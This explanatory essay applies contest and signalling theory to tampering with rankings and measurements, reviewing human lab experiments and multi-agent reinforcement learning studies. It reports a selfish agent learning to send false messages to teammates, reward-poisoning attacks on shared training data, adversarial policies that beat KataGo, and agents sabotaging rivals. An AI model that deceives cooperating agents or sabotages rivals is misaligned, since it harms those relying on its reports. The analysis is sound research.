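For the proof, let someone of quality θ receive sθ^β when others recognise that quality, where s is the stakes. Sending signal a costs them D(a)·θ^(−σ), where D(a) describes how hard the signal is to produce.

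1. Seeming slightly better than θ brings an extra sβθ^(β−1) per unit of quality. In equilibrium, the stronger signal must cost exactly that much more, or people would exaggerate.
2. D must therefore rise by sβθ^(β−1)·θ^σ per unit of quality.
3. Adding up these increases from zero to θ gives D = sβθ^(β+σ)/(β + σ).
4. Multiplying by θ^(−σ) gives a cost of sβθ^β/(β + σ), which is β/(β + σ) of the reward.

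Neither s nor the shape of D affects the share. If bulbs cost $2 each, every seller would run the lights for half as many hours, use half as many bulbs and spend the same amount. Halving the reward would halve the spending but leave the share at 50 percent. Frankel and Kartik apply this to American college admissions, where some people want shorter and easier tests and others want harder ones. In their model, neither change would reduce the share of the benefit that students use up in competing.

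Competition changes the share of their expected winnings that contestants waste. When they compete for one prize, seeming a little better matters more if there are many rivals, so β rises with the number of contestants. With N contestants whose qualities are evenly spread and a σ of 1, each wastes (N−1)/N of what they can expect to win, as in the basic Tullock contest. Three contestants would therefore each waste two-thirds. Extra prizes lower the share. If the three compete for two prizes, the same equations give between a third and a half, with the best contestants wasting the smallest share.

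These results require the cost to separate into a part that depends on the signal and a part that depends on the person. Frankel and Kartik give an example where it doesn't, because better people's advantage shrinks as signals get larger. Raising the stakes then moves the waste from near 50 percent towards 100 percent. This could happen with software agents if a large enough campaign costs about the same regardless of the quality behind it. In another example, the advantage grows with the size of the signal, and higher stakes reduce the waste from near a half towards a third.

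### Does it help to make tampering more expensive?

Doubling the cost of faking halves the loss in the lamp model, but doubling the price of bulbs saves nothing, because buyers read the two signals differently. A fake rating point always raises the buyers' estimate by one point, so its value stays the same when its cost goes up, and sellers buy fewer. What buyers infer from an hour of light depends on how long everyone else's displays are. When bulbs get more expensive and all displays get shorter, each hour becomes better evidence of quality and earns more, which exactly offsets its higher cost.

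Unlike the fake reviews, the spending on displays also serves to deter sellers of worse bulbs from imitating it, so it has to be large enough to make imitation unprofitable for them. Their potential gain from imitation does not depend on the price of a bulb, so the spending needed to deter them does not either.

One way to tell which model fits a real measurement is to ask what its users would still learn if all tampering stopped. A product rating would still contain the opinions of real customers, and a software agent's score would still reflect how well it did its task. The signal-jamming model seems closer for these measurements, and making tampering more expensive should reduce the waste. By contrast, buyers would know nothing about the bulbs without the displays. Fake reviews can also work like the displays, as they do in Yasui and Yoshimoto's model.

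Where the bulb model does fit, the useful change is to raise costs mainly for bad products. Some animals' signals appear to work this way, since they are easy for healthy animals to produce but very hard for weak ones. Technology can also have the opposite effect, as when a language model writes an equally good cover letter for any applicant. Better applicants then have little advantage left in producing the signal, so it either wastes nearly all the value at stake or stops distinguishing them from the rest.

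### How a stricter test burdens those who deserve to pass

Many measurements are used to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a "trusted seller" badge. Computer scientists call the problem of making such decisions about people who adapt to the rule "strategic classification". The usual response is to make the rule stricter. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines how stricter rules affect qualified applicants.

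Suppose a marketplace has 100 sellers whose true scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and it wants to give a badge to those whose true score is at least 50. The badge is worth $100 and faking costs $5 a point, so sellers will fake as many as 20 points to reach the threshold.

| Threshold | Undeserved badges | Spent by unqualified sellers | Spent by qualified sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | $1,000 | $0 |
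| 60 | 10 | $750 | $250 |
| 70 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

A threshold of 70 makes every decision correct. Total spending is the same as before, but now it all comes from sellers who deserve the badge. A seller with a true score of 49 would have to spend $105 to reach the threshold, so they give up, while a seller with a true score of 55 spends $75 to get a badge they already deserve.

Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted, which here rises from zero to $20. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any threshold more accurate than the one the institution would choose if nobody adapted also increases this burden. They recommend a threshold between that one and the most accurate one, depending on the harm that each kind of error does. For example, a disaster relief agency should not make people in need spend a lot to prove it, but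 it also cannot afford to help everyone who pretends to be in need.

Qualified sellers who refuse to fake anything, or are bad at it, do worst. At a threshold of 70, an honest seller with a true score of 65 gets no badge. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models how institutions and users adapt to each other over time. In the model, harsh institutions also reject good users who do not inflate their scores. An AI agent that follows instructions not to game its tests would be in the same position if gaming by its rivals had led the operator to raise the pass mark.

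The burden can also fall unevenly between groups. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the score threshold therefore widens the gap between what creditworthy black and white borrowers must spend to qualify. They assumed the cost of raising a score by one point rather than measuring it, so their case study indicates which group would bear more of the burden but not how large the burden is.

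This seems to conflict with Frankel and Kartik, in whose model less tampering goes with greater accuracy. But their designer can reduce what each rating point is worth, whereas a badge is worth $100 wherever the threshold is, so moving the threshold only changes who has to spend effort to reach it. A marketplace that replaced the badge with a gradual scale might avoid part of the burden. The designer's objective also matters. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) finds that some objectives make a harmful equilibrium inevitable.

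### Whether the information is worth the cost

A wasteful signal may still be better than no signal. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* studies a labour market where firms invest more in workers they believe to be better. Without signals, firms treat everyone as average, so they invest too little in the best workers and too much in the worst. Suppose that a worker who is twice as good is worth four times as much and can send the same signal at a quarter of the cost. Signalling then uses up half of the workers' gains, and it is better than no signalling only if the standard deviation of quality is larger than the mean. If the worker who is twice as good could send the signal at 1/256 of the cost (a strain elasticity of 8 instead of 2), signalling would use up only a fifth of the gains, and a standard deviation above half of the mean would be enough.

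In that labour market, competition between firms passes the whole value of the information on to the workers. A ranking prize may be much larger or smaller than the value of a correct ranking. Buyers lost $200 on the day that Owen's worse lamp was in first place, so a wrong order throughout the ten-day sale would cost them $2,000. If the marketplace had no information and chose the order by tossing a coin, buyers would lose $1,000 on average. Signals that revealed the better lamp and used up half of the sellers' $1,000 prize would therefore cost $500 and save buyers $1,000. If the better lamp were worth only $1 more to each buyer instead of $4, the coin toss would cost buyers $250 on average, and the signals would still cost $500.

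This defence works only for signals that give buyers information they would not otherwise have. When Ruth and Owen pad ratings that already reflect customers' honest opinions, buyers learn nothing from the extra spending, and it can lead them to buy the wrong lamp if Owen is the better faker.

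## Laboratory experiments with people

Laboratory experiments can test the models' predictions about spending, because the experimenter sets the value of the prize and sees every bid.

The standard experiment copies Tullock's lottery, where each dollar buys one ticket. Students at computers each receive some money, called an endowment. They bid any part of it for a prize, with no refund if they lose, then see the result and play again, often for 20 or 30 rounds. The economists Millner and Pratt published the first such experiment in 1989. Pairs of people competed for $8, so each would bid $2 in the Nash equilibrium, but on average they bid significantly more.

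*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments of this kind. In 28 of them, people bid significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by 10 to 256 percent. The median overbidding was 72 percent.

How much waste this implies depends on the number of contestants. Two people who overbid by 72 percent spend 86 percent of the prize between them. Four people who do the same spend 129 percent of it, because the equilibrium amount alone comes to 75 percent. One experiment in the review, by Lim and colleagues, varied the number of contestants:

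| Contestants | Overbidding | Dissipation ratio in equilibrium | Actual dissipation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 61% | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 230% | 0.89 | 2.93 |

In theory, average spending cannot exceed the prize, but the groups of nine spent almost three times as much.

The theory does better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall. Most of these predictions hold up in *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018). Total spending rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and falls when luck matters more or when one side is much stronger. The evidence on moving first is mixed, partly because people who move second often try to even the odds instead of maximising their profit.

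### Why people overbid

One explanation for overbidding is that people make mistakes. Sheremeta tested it by changing only the endowment. Four people competed for 120 points, so the equilibrium bid was 22.5. Someone who picked bids at random would average 30 points with an endowment of 60, and 20 with an endowment of 40. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. This doesn't prove that people bid at random, since people with larger endowments may be willing to spend more. But the only two experiments in the review without significant overbidding had low limits on bids, such as 20 points for a prize of 72.

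Overbidding is an easy mistake to make because it costs little. In a four-person contest for $1,000, someone who bids the equilibrium amount of $187.50 expects a profit of $62.50, and someone who bids twice as much still expects $25. Each round shows only who won, so a person may need many rounds to notice the difference. Wrong guesses about the rival are a less likely cause of overbidding. In a two-person lottery, someone who expects the rival to bid anything other than the equilibrium amount does best by bidding less than that amount.

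People may also enjoy winning. After 30 ordinary rounds, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero, and more than 40 percent of them still spent money on a bid. Those who did also tended to bid more in the ordinary rounds, though the correlation was only 0.31. Some may have bid because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, and people who were confused about the ordinary contest may have been confused about this one too.

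In other experiments, the contestants shared the prize in proportion to their bids, and overbidding fell. This result fits both explanations, because sharing the prize makes the feedback clearer and leaves no single winner.

A third explanation is that people care how their earnings compare with other people's. Mago and colleagues, whose work Sheremeta reviews, found that 67 percent of their participants behaved this way. In theory, this can double bids. Suppose Ruth and Owen each care only about making more profit than the other. If Ruth bids x, Owen bids y and the prize is V, Ruth maximises V(x − y)/(x + y) − x + y. In equilibrium, both bid V/2. For the $1,000 prize, each bids $500 instead of $250, so together they spend the full value of the prize.

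Participants also bid less if they had earned their endowment beforehand, or if they received it in small instalments instead of all at once. Sheremeta's later review adds that impulsivity may be one of the most important causes of high bids. Researchers measured impulsivity with a short test whose questions have tempting wrong answers.

People can also learn to avoid the waste. When two contestants could talk, they usually agreed to bid close to zero. Meeting the same rival repeatedly had no clear effect alone across the 30 experiments.

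### Attackers and defenders

In these lotteries, everyone wants the same prize. *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2016) instead separated attack from defence by dividing 276 people into 46 groups of six, each with three attackers and three defenders. Everyone received 20 units per round and could contribute any part of this to their side's pool. If the attackers' pool was larger, they took everything the defenders had not contributed. Otherwise, both sides kept what they had left. Each group played five rounds under these rules and five under modified rules, giving 92 five-round blocks in total.

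Defenders survived about 70 percent of the attacks. Under the basic rules, attackers and defenders each started a round with 20 units. The average attacker spent about 7.7 units and the average defender about 10.6, which together made up 46 percent of what the two sides had received. Attackers ended a round with about 14 units, including what they had captured, and defenders with about 7. The prize was whatever the defender had not spent, about 9.4 units on average. The two sides together spent about twice that amount, so the dissipation ratio was about 2.

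The paper compares this spending with equilibrium amounts of 10.15 for attackers and 9.77 for defenders, and concludes that attackers spent too little. The comparison appears to be wrong, because the equilibrium probabilities listed in the paper give an average of only about 3.4 units per attacker and 3.3 per defender. These averages reach roughly 10 only when summed over three people. Compared with the per-person averages, attackers spent more than twice the equilibrium amount and defenders more than three times. A later experiment, *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, also found that both sides spent more than predicted, although its attackers spent almost the same as those in 2016.

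Critics can object that the game's rules produce its result. A tie counts as a successful defence, and a defeated defender loses everything, while an attacker can avoid any loss by staying out. Defenders would survive 67.55 percent of rounds even if everyone played the equilibrium strategy. Their high survival rate is therefore weak evidence about human nature, and no reason to expect seven out of ten attempts to tamper with a ranking to fail.

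De Dreu and colleagues can reply that attackers did worse than expected from the rules alone, winning 22.5 percent of the basic rounds compared with 32.45 percent in equilibrium. Poor coordination seems to be part of the reason. When the members of each side decided one after another and could see the earlier decisions, the attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent with the same payoffs. The total wealth left at the end of a round hardly changed, so better coordination mostly moved wealth from defenders to attackers. They also note that about 40 percent of hostile takeovers and a third of attacks by animals that hunt in groups succeed. This is weaker support, because real attackers can choose their moment and their target.

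In these games, participants could only fight or keep their money. *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024) added a third option for some participants. One attacker faced one defender for 60 rounds, and each player had 20 units per round. In 59 of the 121 pairs, both players could also invest in production, which paid 30 units if they invested enough. They did not know in advance whether they needed to invest 9 or 17 units.

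| Average per round | Fighting only | With production |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on attack | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Spent on defence | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Rounds that the attacker won | 30% | 27% |
| Attacker's earnings | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Defender's earnings | 7.5 | 14.5 |

When people could also invest in production, they spent about two-fifths less on the conflict, which brought spending down to roughly the equilibrium level. This fits the explanation that people overbid by mistake, because someone who puts 12 units into production has only 8 left to waste on fighting. But people did not attack or win significantly less often. Defenders also kept reacting to attacks, investing about 0.3 units less in production for each additional unit of attack in the previous round. A seller who has to keep watching for fake reviews may similarly have less time to improve the lamp.

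### Groups that punish their own members

People in groups waste even more relative to the prediction. *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2007) compared lotteries between two individuals with lotteries between two teams of four. Each participant had 1,000 points to spend per round, and every member of the winning side received 1,000 points, however much they contributed. In equilibrium, each side spends 250 points regardless of its size, because team members leave the spending to one another.

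In some of the team contests, members could see who had contributed what and then punish each other, giving up one point to take three from a teammate. In theory, nobody should do this, but people did, and they mostly punished those who had contributed little. The table shows the last five of 20 rounds, when spending had settled. The ratios are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Contest | Ratio in equilibrium | Actual ratio | Actual loss as a share of predicted loss |
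|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 0.50 | 0.90 | 179% |
| Four against four | 0.125 | 0.32 | 257% |
| Four against four with punishment, bids only | 0.125 | 0.77 | 612% |
| The same, with the cost of punishment | 0.125 | 1.09 | 869% |

The 869 percent figure is so high partly because the prediction is so low. In absolute terms, teams with punishment wasted only slightly more of the prize than two individuals did, and teams without punishment wasted much less. Each version also had only eight pairs of teams. Still, bids were more than twice as high with punishment as without it, a statistically significant difference.

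In many other experiments, punishment helps groups because it makes people contribute to something useful. Here the contributions were pure waste, so punishment made everyone poorer. Similarly, De Dreu and colleagues found that when attackers could punish each other, they contributed more but won no more often.

A single owner of all four team members would not need punishment. The owner would compete for the whole 4,000 points and spend 1,000 in equilibrium, which gives a dissipation ratio of 0.5. Teams without punishment spent less than this, at 642 points per side, and teams with punishment spent more, at 1,530. Free-riding within a team therefore limits waste, but this limit might not apply to a company that runs many AI agents towards one goal.

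### Sabotage and false reports

Contestants can also gain by making their rivals look worse. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011), people worked harder and sabotaged more when the gap between the winner's and the losers' pay was larger. They sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage".

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants could tamper with the measurement itself. Working in groups of eight, 160 students addressed and stuffed envelopes for half an hour. Each earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in some groups the best worker also won a $25 bonus. Afterwards, each student counted and graded everyone else's envelopes, and a postal worker did the same as an independent check.

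When only the experimenter's assessment affected pay, the bonus raised output by about one envelope per person. When pay depended on the average assessment by the experimenter and the seven rivals, output was about 2.5 envelopes lower, which was less than students had produced without any bonus. Rivals credited each other with about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the postal worker did. Only 60 percent of these students had expected an accurate count, and the paper attributes the fall in output mainly to the expectation of inaccurate counts.

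The dissipation ratio would miss almost all of this loss, because the students spent nothing to make a false report. The loss was the work they no longer thought worth doing. If AI agents grade each other's work, low spending on tampering could hide a similar loss.

Students also lied much less than they could have. To have the best chance of winning the bonus, each should have reported that all seven rivals had produced nothing. However, they marked rivals down slightly even when their reports did not affect anyone's pay, although the evidence for this is weaker.

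### Who should pay the fine for cheating?

Contestants often have someone behind them who shares the winnings, such as an athlete's coach. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) tested whether that person should also share the fine for cheating. In the main experiment, 248 participants were split into teams of one contestant and one manager, and pairs of teams competed for shares of a 90-unit prize. The contestant paid for the effort and received two-thirds of the team's winnings, and the manager received the rest. Both said whether they wanted to cheat, and the computer carried out one of their choices at random. Cheating doubled the effect of the contestant's effort, but an audit caught it a quarter of the time.

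If only the contestant pays the fine, it does not deter the manager from cheating. Sharing the fine makes the manager more careful and the contestant less so. In theory, this reduces cheating when the fine is high but increases it when the fine is low, because contestants then start to cheat before managers stop. The table shows how often participants chose to cheat, including in two extra versions with a fine of 40.

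| Fine | Who pays | Predicted cheating | Actual cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Contestant | 50% | 61% |
| 65 | Both | 25% | 53% |
| 55 | Contestant | 50% | 62% |
| 55 | Both | 75% | 62% |
| 40 | Contestant | 50% | 58% |
| 40 | Both | 100% | 63% |

Sharing the high fine reduced cheating, but only in the second half of the experiment, and the statistical evidence was fairly weak. Sharing the lower fines did not significantly increase cheating. In the main experiment, managers who paid none of the fine chose to cheat about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for those who paid a share.

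Given their teams' decisions about whether to cheat, contestants spent 15 to 32 percent more on effort than the theory predicts. They overspent most when both teams cheated. In theory, they should then spend as much as when neither team cheats, because the two advantages cancel out. When both sides cheat, they may therefore waste more than they spend on the tampering itself.

### Which causes could apply to software

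The 72 percent figure describes mostly students who played for small sums, so it is not a forecast for AI agents. Participants in Abbink and colleagues' experiment, for example, earned an average of £7.83. Some of the causes also seem specifically human, such as enjoying winning and spending unearned money more freely. A program would have these tendencies only if its training had produced them, which is possible for a language model trained on human writing.

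Error is more likely to carry over to AI agents. A program that learns by trial and error has to try bad bids to learn that they are bad. If it is told only whether it won, it faces the same problem as the students, because a bid of twice the equilibrium amount earns only slightly less on average than the equilibrium bid. A limit on each agent's budget could then reduce waste, as low limits on bids did in the laboratory. The limit would have to be close to the equilibrium amount, since students with a generous endowment overbid even though they never had to spend it all.

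AI agents could put more weight on relative standing than people do, even if the agents feel nothing. Suppose a developer tests ten agents against each other, keeps the one with the highest profit and deletes the rest. An agent can then survive by reducing its rivals' profits as well as by increasing its own. Sheremeta notes that evolutionary models of contests describe this kind of selection with the same formula used for people who care about status. Developers could remove this cause of overspending by judging each agent on its own profit instead of its rank.

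Software might also lack the restraint that many participants showed. A student who reported two envelopes too few could have reported none, and may have held back out of honesty or embarrassment. An agent trained only to win the bonus would have neither reason to hold back.

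## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent starts to learn sabotage when one of its early random actions happens to hit a rival and the agent then collects more reward than usual. The rival learns in the same way, and once it faces an attacker, dodging and hitting back also increase its reward.

### Apples and beams

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which two reinforcement learning agents collect apples in a small grid world. Each apple is worth one point, and a new one appears in the same place after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a while, but firing itself earns no points. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the agents trained for 40 million steps.

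Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone, since one agent could not have picked them all. Leibo and colleagues then paired aggressive and peaceful agents in different combinations. Most of the conflicts they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. Two attackers typically take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for games with very many agents, produced similar behaviour. Its agents learned to rush for the food first and then try to kill any agent that came close.

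Patient agents attacked more. Hitting a rival benefits an agent only later, when it collects apples that the rival would have taken, and the agent values an apple t steps away at γ^t of an apple now. With γ = 0.99, an apple 20 steps away counts for 0.82. With γ = 0.9, it counts for only 0.12, so the hit hardly seems worth the time.

Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves earn more by hunting together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative, because coordinating a hunt is harder to learn than hunting alone. In both games, larger networks favoured the behaviour that was harder to learn, so greater ability could make agents that compete for a ranking either more or less wasteful.

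### Counter-strategies in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders first get time to prepare while the seekers cannot move. At each step after that, the hiders score +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite. Neither team earns any direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

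| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| about 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| about 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| about 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the room and lock them |
| about 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

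The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. An agent can ride a box because the simulation lets it push itself along while standing on the box it is holding. People who run a shared measurement may likewise fail to foresee all the ways agents can tamper with it.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes as a defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

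The experiment cannot show how much waste this effort caused. The two teams' scores always add up to zero, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area. The total is the same whether the hiders spend the preparation time moving boxes or standing still, and they have no other use for that time.

### False messages

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) studied a closer parallel to tampering with a shared measurement. They first trained a team of agents to coordinate by sending each other messages. They then replaced one member with a new agent and trained it to maximize only its own reward while the others stayed fixed. Finally, they let the team learn again.

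In two tasks, six agents explore a grid and earn a point for each cell that no agent has visited. In the third, 16 agents move through a crowded warehouse and earn a point for every step they spend at their own goal. They cannot see each other's positions, so they need the messages to avoid each other. The totals below follow from the paper's averages.

| Task | Selfish agent's messages | Selfish agent | Each teammate | Total |
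|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the whole grid | off | 45.5 | 58.6 | 338.5 |
| | on | 103.7 | 45.6 | 331.7 |
| | on, team retrained | 32.9 | 60.8 | 336.9 |
| Explore one half | off | 27.6 | 47.5 | 265.1 |
| | on | 90.9 | 34.8 | 264.9 |
| | on, team retrained | 10.4 | 50.8 | 264.4 |
| Reach goals | off | 17.8 | 28.0 | 437.8 |
| | on | 37.7 | 8.9 | 171.2 |
| | on, team retrained | 5.6 | 27.1 | 412.1 |

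The researchers trained a second program to decode the messages and found that the selfish agent was sending false information about where it had been or where it was going. Its designers had not rewarded it for deception. In another test, where the selfish agent had half of the grid to itself and nothing to gain from misleading the others, its messages made no difference to the scores.

In the exploration tasks, the lies moved points from the team to the selfish agent and barely changed the total, but in the warehouse they reduced the total by 61 percent. The selfish agent gained about 20 points there and its teammates lost about 287, an externality ratio of roughly 14. This ratio is imprecise because the selfish agent's score varied a lot between episodes. The dissipation ratio would be zero, since sending messages uses no resources. The whole loss came from bad decisions by agents that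 relied on the false messages.

Retraining restored most of the team's score and left the selfish agent worse off than if it had been silent. Each side did well when it was the last to learn, but Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both keep learning together to future work. The selfish agent also needed more training than the team had needed to learn to cooperate. It took 40 million simulated steps compared with the team's 20 million for the whole grid, and 15 million compared with 2 million for half the grid. Later work such as *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) also trains teams to resist malicious messages, which can spread and quickly break down a team's coordination.

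A tamperer can also alter the data that agents learn from. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), an outsider changes the rewards in a shared data set to make several learners adopt the behaviour it wants. The paper measures the effort of tampering by the total size of these changes.

Attacking all the learners together can take much less tampering than attacking each one separately. Suppose two learners each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 3, and if both choose B, each gets 0. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 2. An attacker who wants both to choose A doesn't need to change any rewards, because A gives each learner more than B whatever the other chooses. But an attacker who looks at each learner's rewards separately sees only that A gives 3 or 1 and B gives 2 or 0.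 Since A's 1 is less than B's 2, this attacker would have to alter at least one reward for each learner to be sure that both choose A. Wu and colleagues do not include a defender, so their model counts only the effort spent on tampering.

### The cost of defending a Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then captures the ring. The attacker was trained with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo and won more than 97 percent of their games. Although it loses to human amateurs, it would place near the top of a league that ranked programs by wins against KataGo.

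*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested several defenses against such attacks. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. The researchers also put an older version through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a weakness and the defender then learned to resist it. The table gives training in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work by one V100 chip. A program plays better when it searches more before each move.

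| Program under attack | Its training | Attacker's training | Program's search per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, before any defence | 21,681 | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 1,865 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 28,296 | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker | 28,296 | 7,337 | 65,536 | 42% |

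The attackers used between 5 and 26 percent as much computation as the programs they attacked. This comparison overstates the computation used for defence, because most of the defender's computation went into learning to play Go well. The nine rounds added only about 6,600 GPU-days, but the new attacker still needed only about a fifth of that.

However, the new attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched eight times as much before each move. This defence could use a lot of computation over time, since the defender has to do the extra search in every game, while the attacker trains only once.

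Tseng and colleagues also found that, over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time but kept losing to new variations on the same trick, even though a human amateur could easily have countered them. The theoretical model of attack and defence gave the defender a single cost per unit of effort, but in Go that cost seems to be low for attacks the defender has seen and much higher for attacks it hasn't.

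The tests also favoured the attacker because it could train against a defender that had stopped learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that keeps updating while the attacker is still looking for a weakness. The operator of a real ranking could also keep updating its defence, provided it noticed the attack.

### Do agents have to keep escalating?

Some agents try to influence what their rivals learn. An ordinary learner looks for a small change in its behaviour that would raise its reward, and treats its opponent as fixed. An opponent-shaping learner also predicts how that change will affect what the opponent learns next. The larger the response it expects, the harder it tries to steer the opponent. Each developer might therefore want its agent to shape opponents more strongly than other agents do.

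*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) tested whether this leads to a race. Its agents could also predict each other's choices, which agents from rival companies might not be able to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, they got 30 each if both cooperated and 10 each if both betrayed each other. Ordinary learners ended up with 10. Learners with a shaping strength of 3 got almost 30, but they did not outscore weaker shapers when playing against them. When both had a strength of 30, each got only about 24, so there was little reason to go beyond 3.

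The result was less cooperative in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 30 if both swerve and loses 30 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. A learner with a strength of 3 got 33 against one with a strength of 1, which got about 10. But a learner with a strength of 10 got nothing against one with a strength of 1, so the race again stopped at an intermediate level. Even so, two learners with a strength of 3 got about 21 each, instead of the 30 they could have had by both swerving. With a cruder version of the calculation, strong shapers often crashed.

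These agents faced no penalty for shaping. The race stopped because a learner expected too large a response from its opponent, and better predictions might let it continue for longer. In another of Hutter's games, two agents each choose a number, and each receives twice its own number minus the square of the sum. The more aggressive of two learning methods earned more whichever method the opponent used, so developers who choose separately would pick it. By his formulas, however, two agents using the aggressive method end up with a total of −0.82, compared with 0 for two using the milder method and a best possible total of 0.5.

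Agents can also influence each other with rewards. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent learns when to give part of its reward to another. In one game, an agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if another agent gives up a point to pull a lever. Ordinary learners never get a positive score. If the agent at the door gave 2 points to the agent at the lever, it would keep 8 and the other would end with 1. Yang and colleagues count what an agent gives away in the same units as its reward. Few of the experiments on attacks count the effort of attacking this way.

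### Measuring the waste directly

The apple game is better suited to measuring waste than hide-and-seek or Go. Its scores don't add up to zero, and a step that an agent spends on aiming is a step it can't spend on picking apples. A researcher could train one pair of agents with the beam and another pair without it, then compare their harvests and count what each pair did with its steps. Here is an invented example with two agents and 1,000 steps each:

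| | Beam disabled | Beam enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Steps picking apples | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| Steps attacking | 0 | 300 |
| Steps guarding or dodging | 0 | 200 |
| Steps out of the game | 0 | 250 |
| Apples picked | 400 | 270 |

Without the beam, each step yields 0.2 apples, so the 500 steps spent on attack and defence would have yielded 100 apples. If the prize is the whole harvest of 400 apples, the dissipation ratio is 100/400, or 0.25. The agents also lost 250 steps while they were out of the game, and those steps would have yielded another 50 apples. These losses add up to 150 apples, but the actual loss is 130, because while one agent is out of the game, the other wastes no time racing it to the same apple.

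Both pairs have to train from scratch. If the researcher switched off the beam after training, the agents might keep dodging shots that no longer came, which would make the harvest without the beam look too small.

Measuring only the harvest can miss the waste when agents have time to spare. Suppose only 100 apples grow per episode and 1,250 steps are enough to pick them all. Both pairs then pick 100 apples, even though one pair spent 500 steps fighting. Something similar probably happened in Blumenkamp and Prorok's exploration tasks, where episodes were long enough for the agents to visit nearly every cell despite the lies. One remedy is to give agents a second job that earns a little reward at every step, so that they always lose some reward by fighting. People in Reddmann and colleagues' experiment had a similar alternative when they could invest in production.

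Fighting can even increase the harvest. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues trained groups of agents in an apple-harvesting game, with and without a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Apples in the game grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have picked clean. Groups without the beam often used up the apples before the episode ended, while groups with it harvested much more sustainably because fewer agents were picking at any one time.

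Some of the fighting may still have been wasteful. Perolat and colleagues also compared groups with different numbers of attackers. An agent always did better by attacking, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to attack, but the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not attack. A third kind of group, without the beam, could help separate the benefit of fewer pickers from the harm done by fighting. The game would remove agents from this group at random for as many steps as the beam does. If the group picked more apples than the group with the beam, the difference would be an estimate of how many apples were lost to the fighting itself.

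The result also depends on when the researcher measures it. In the group with the beam, agents soon learned not to fire, since they saw no benefit from it. After about 900 episodes, they were so good at picking apples that they began to exhaust the supply, and the harvest fell to less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, fighting spread and the harvest recovered. A researcher who stopped at episode 1,200 would have seen little fighting and a very poor harvest.

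These steps are hard to count. The measure of peace in this experiment includes the time that victims spend out of the game but not the time that attackers spend chasing and aiming. A count of shots would also leave out the chasing, and it would include accidental shots, because agents in both apple games still chose one of their eight actions at random in a tenth of their steps at the end of training. Those random choices alone produce about 12 shots per 1,000 steps.

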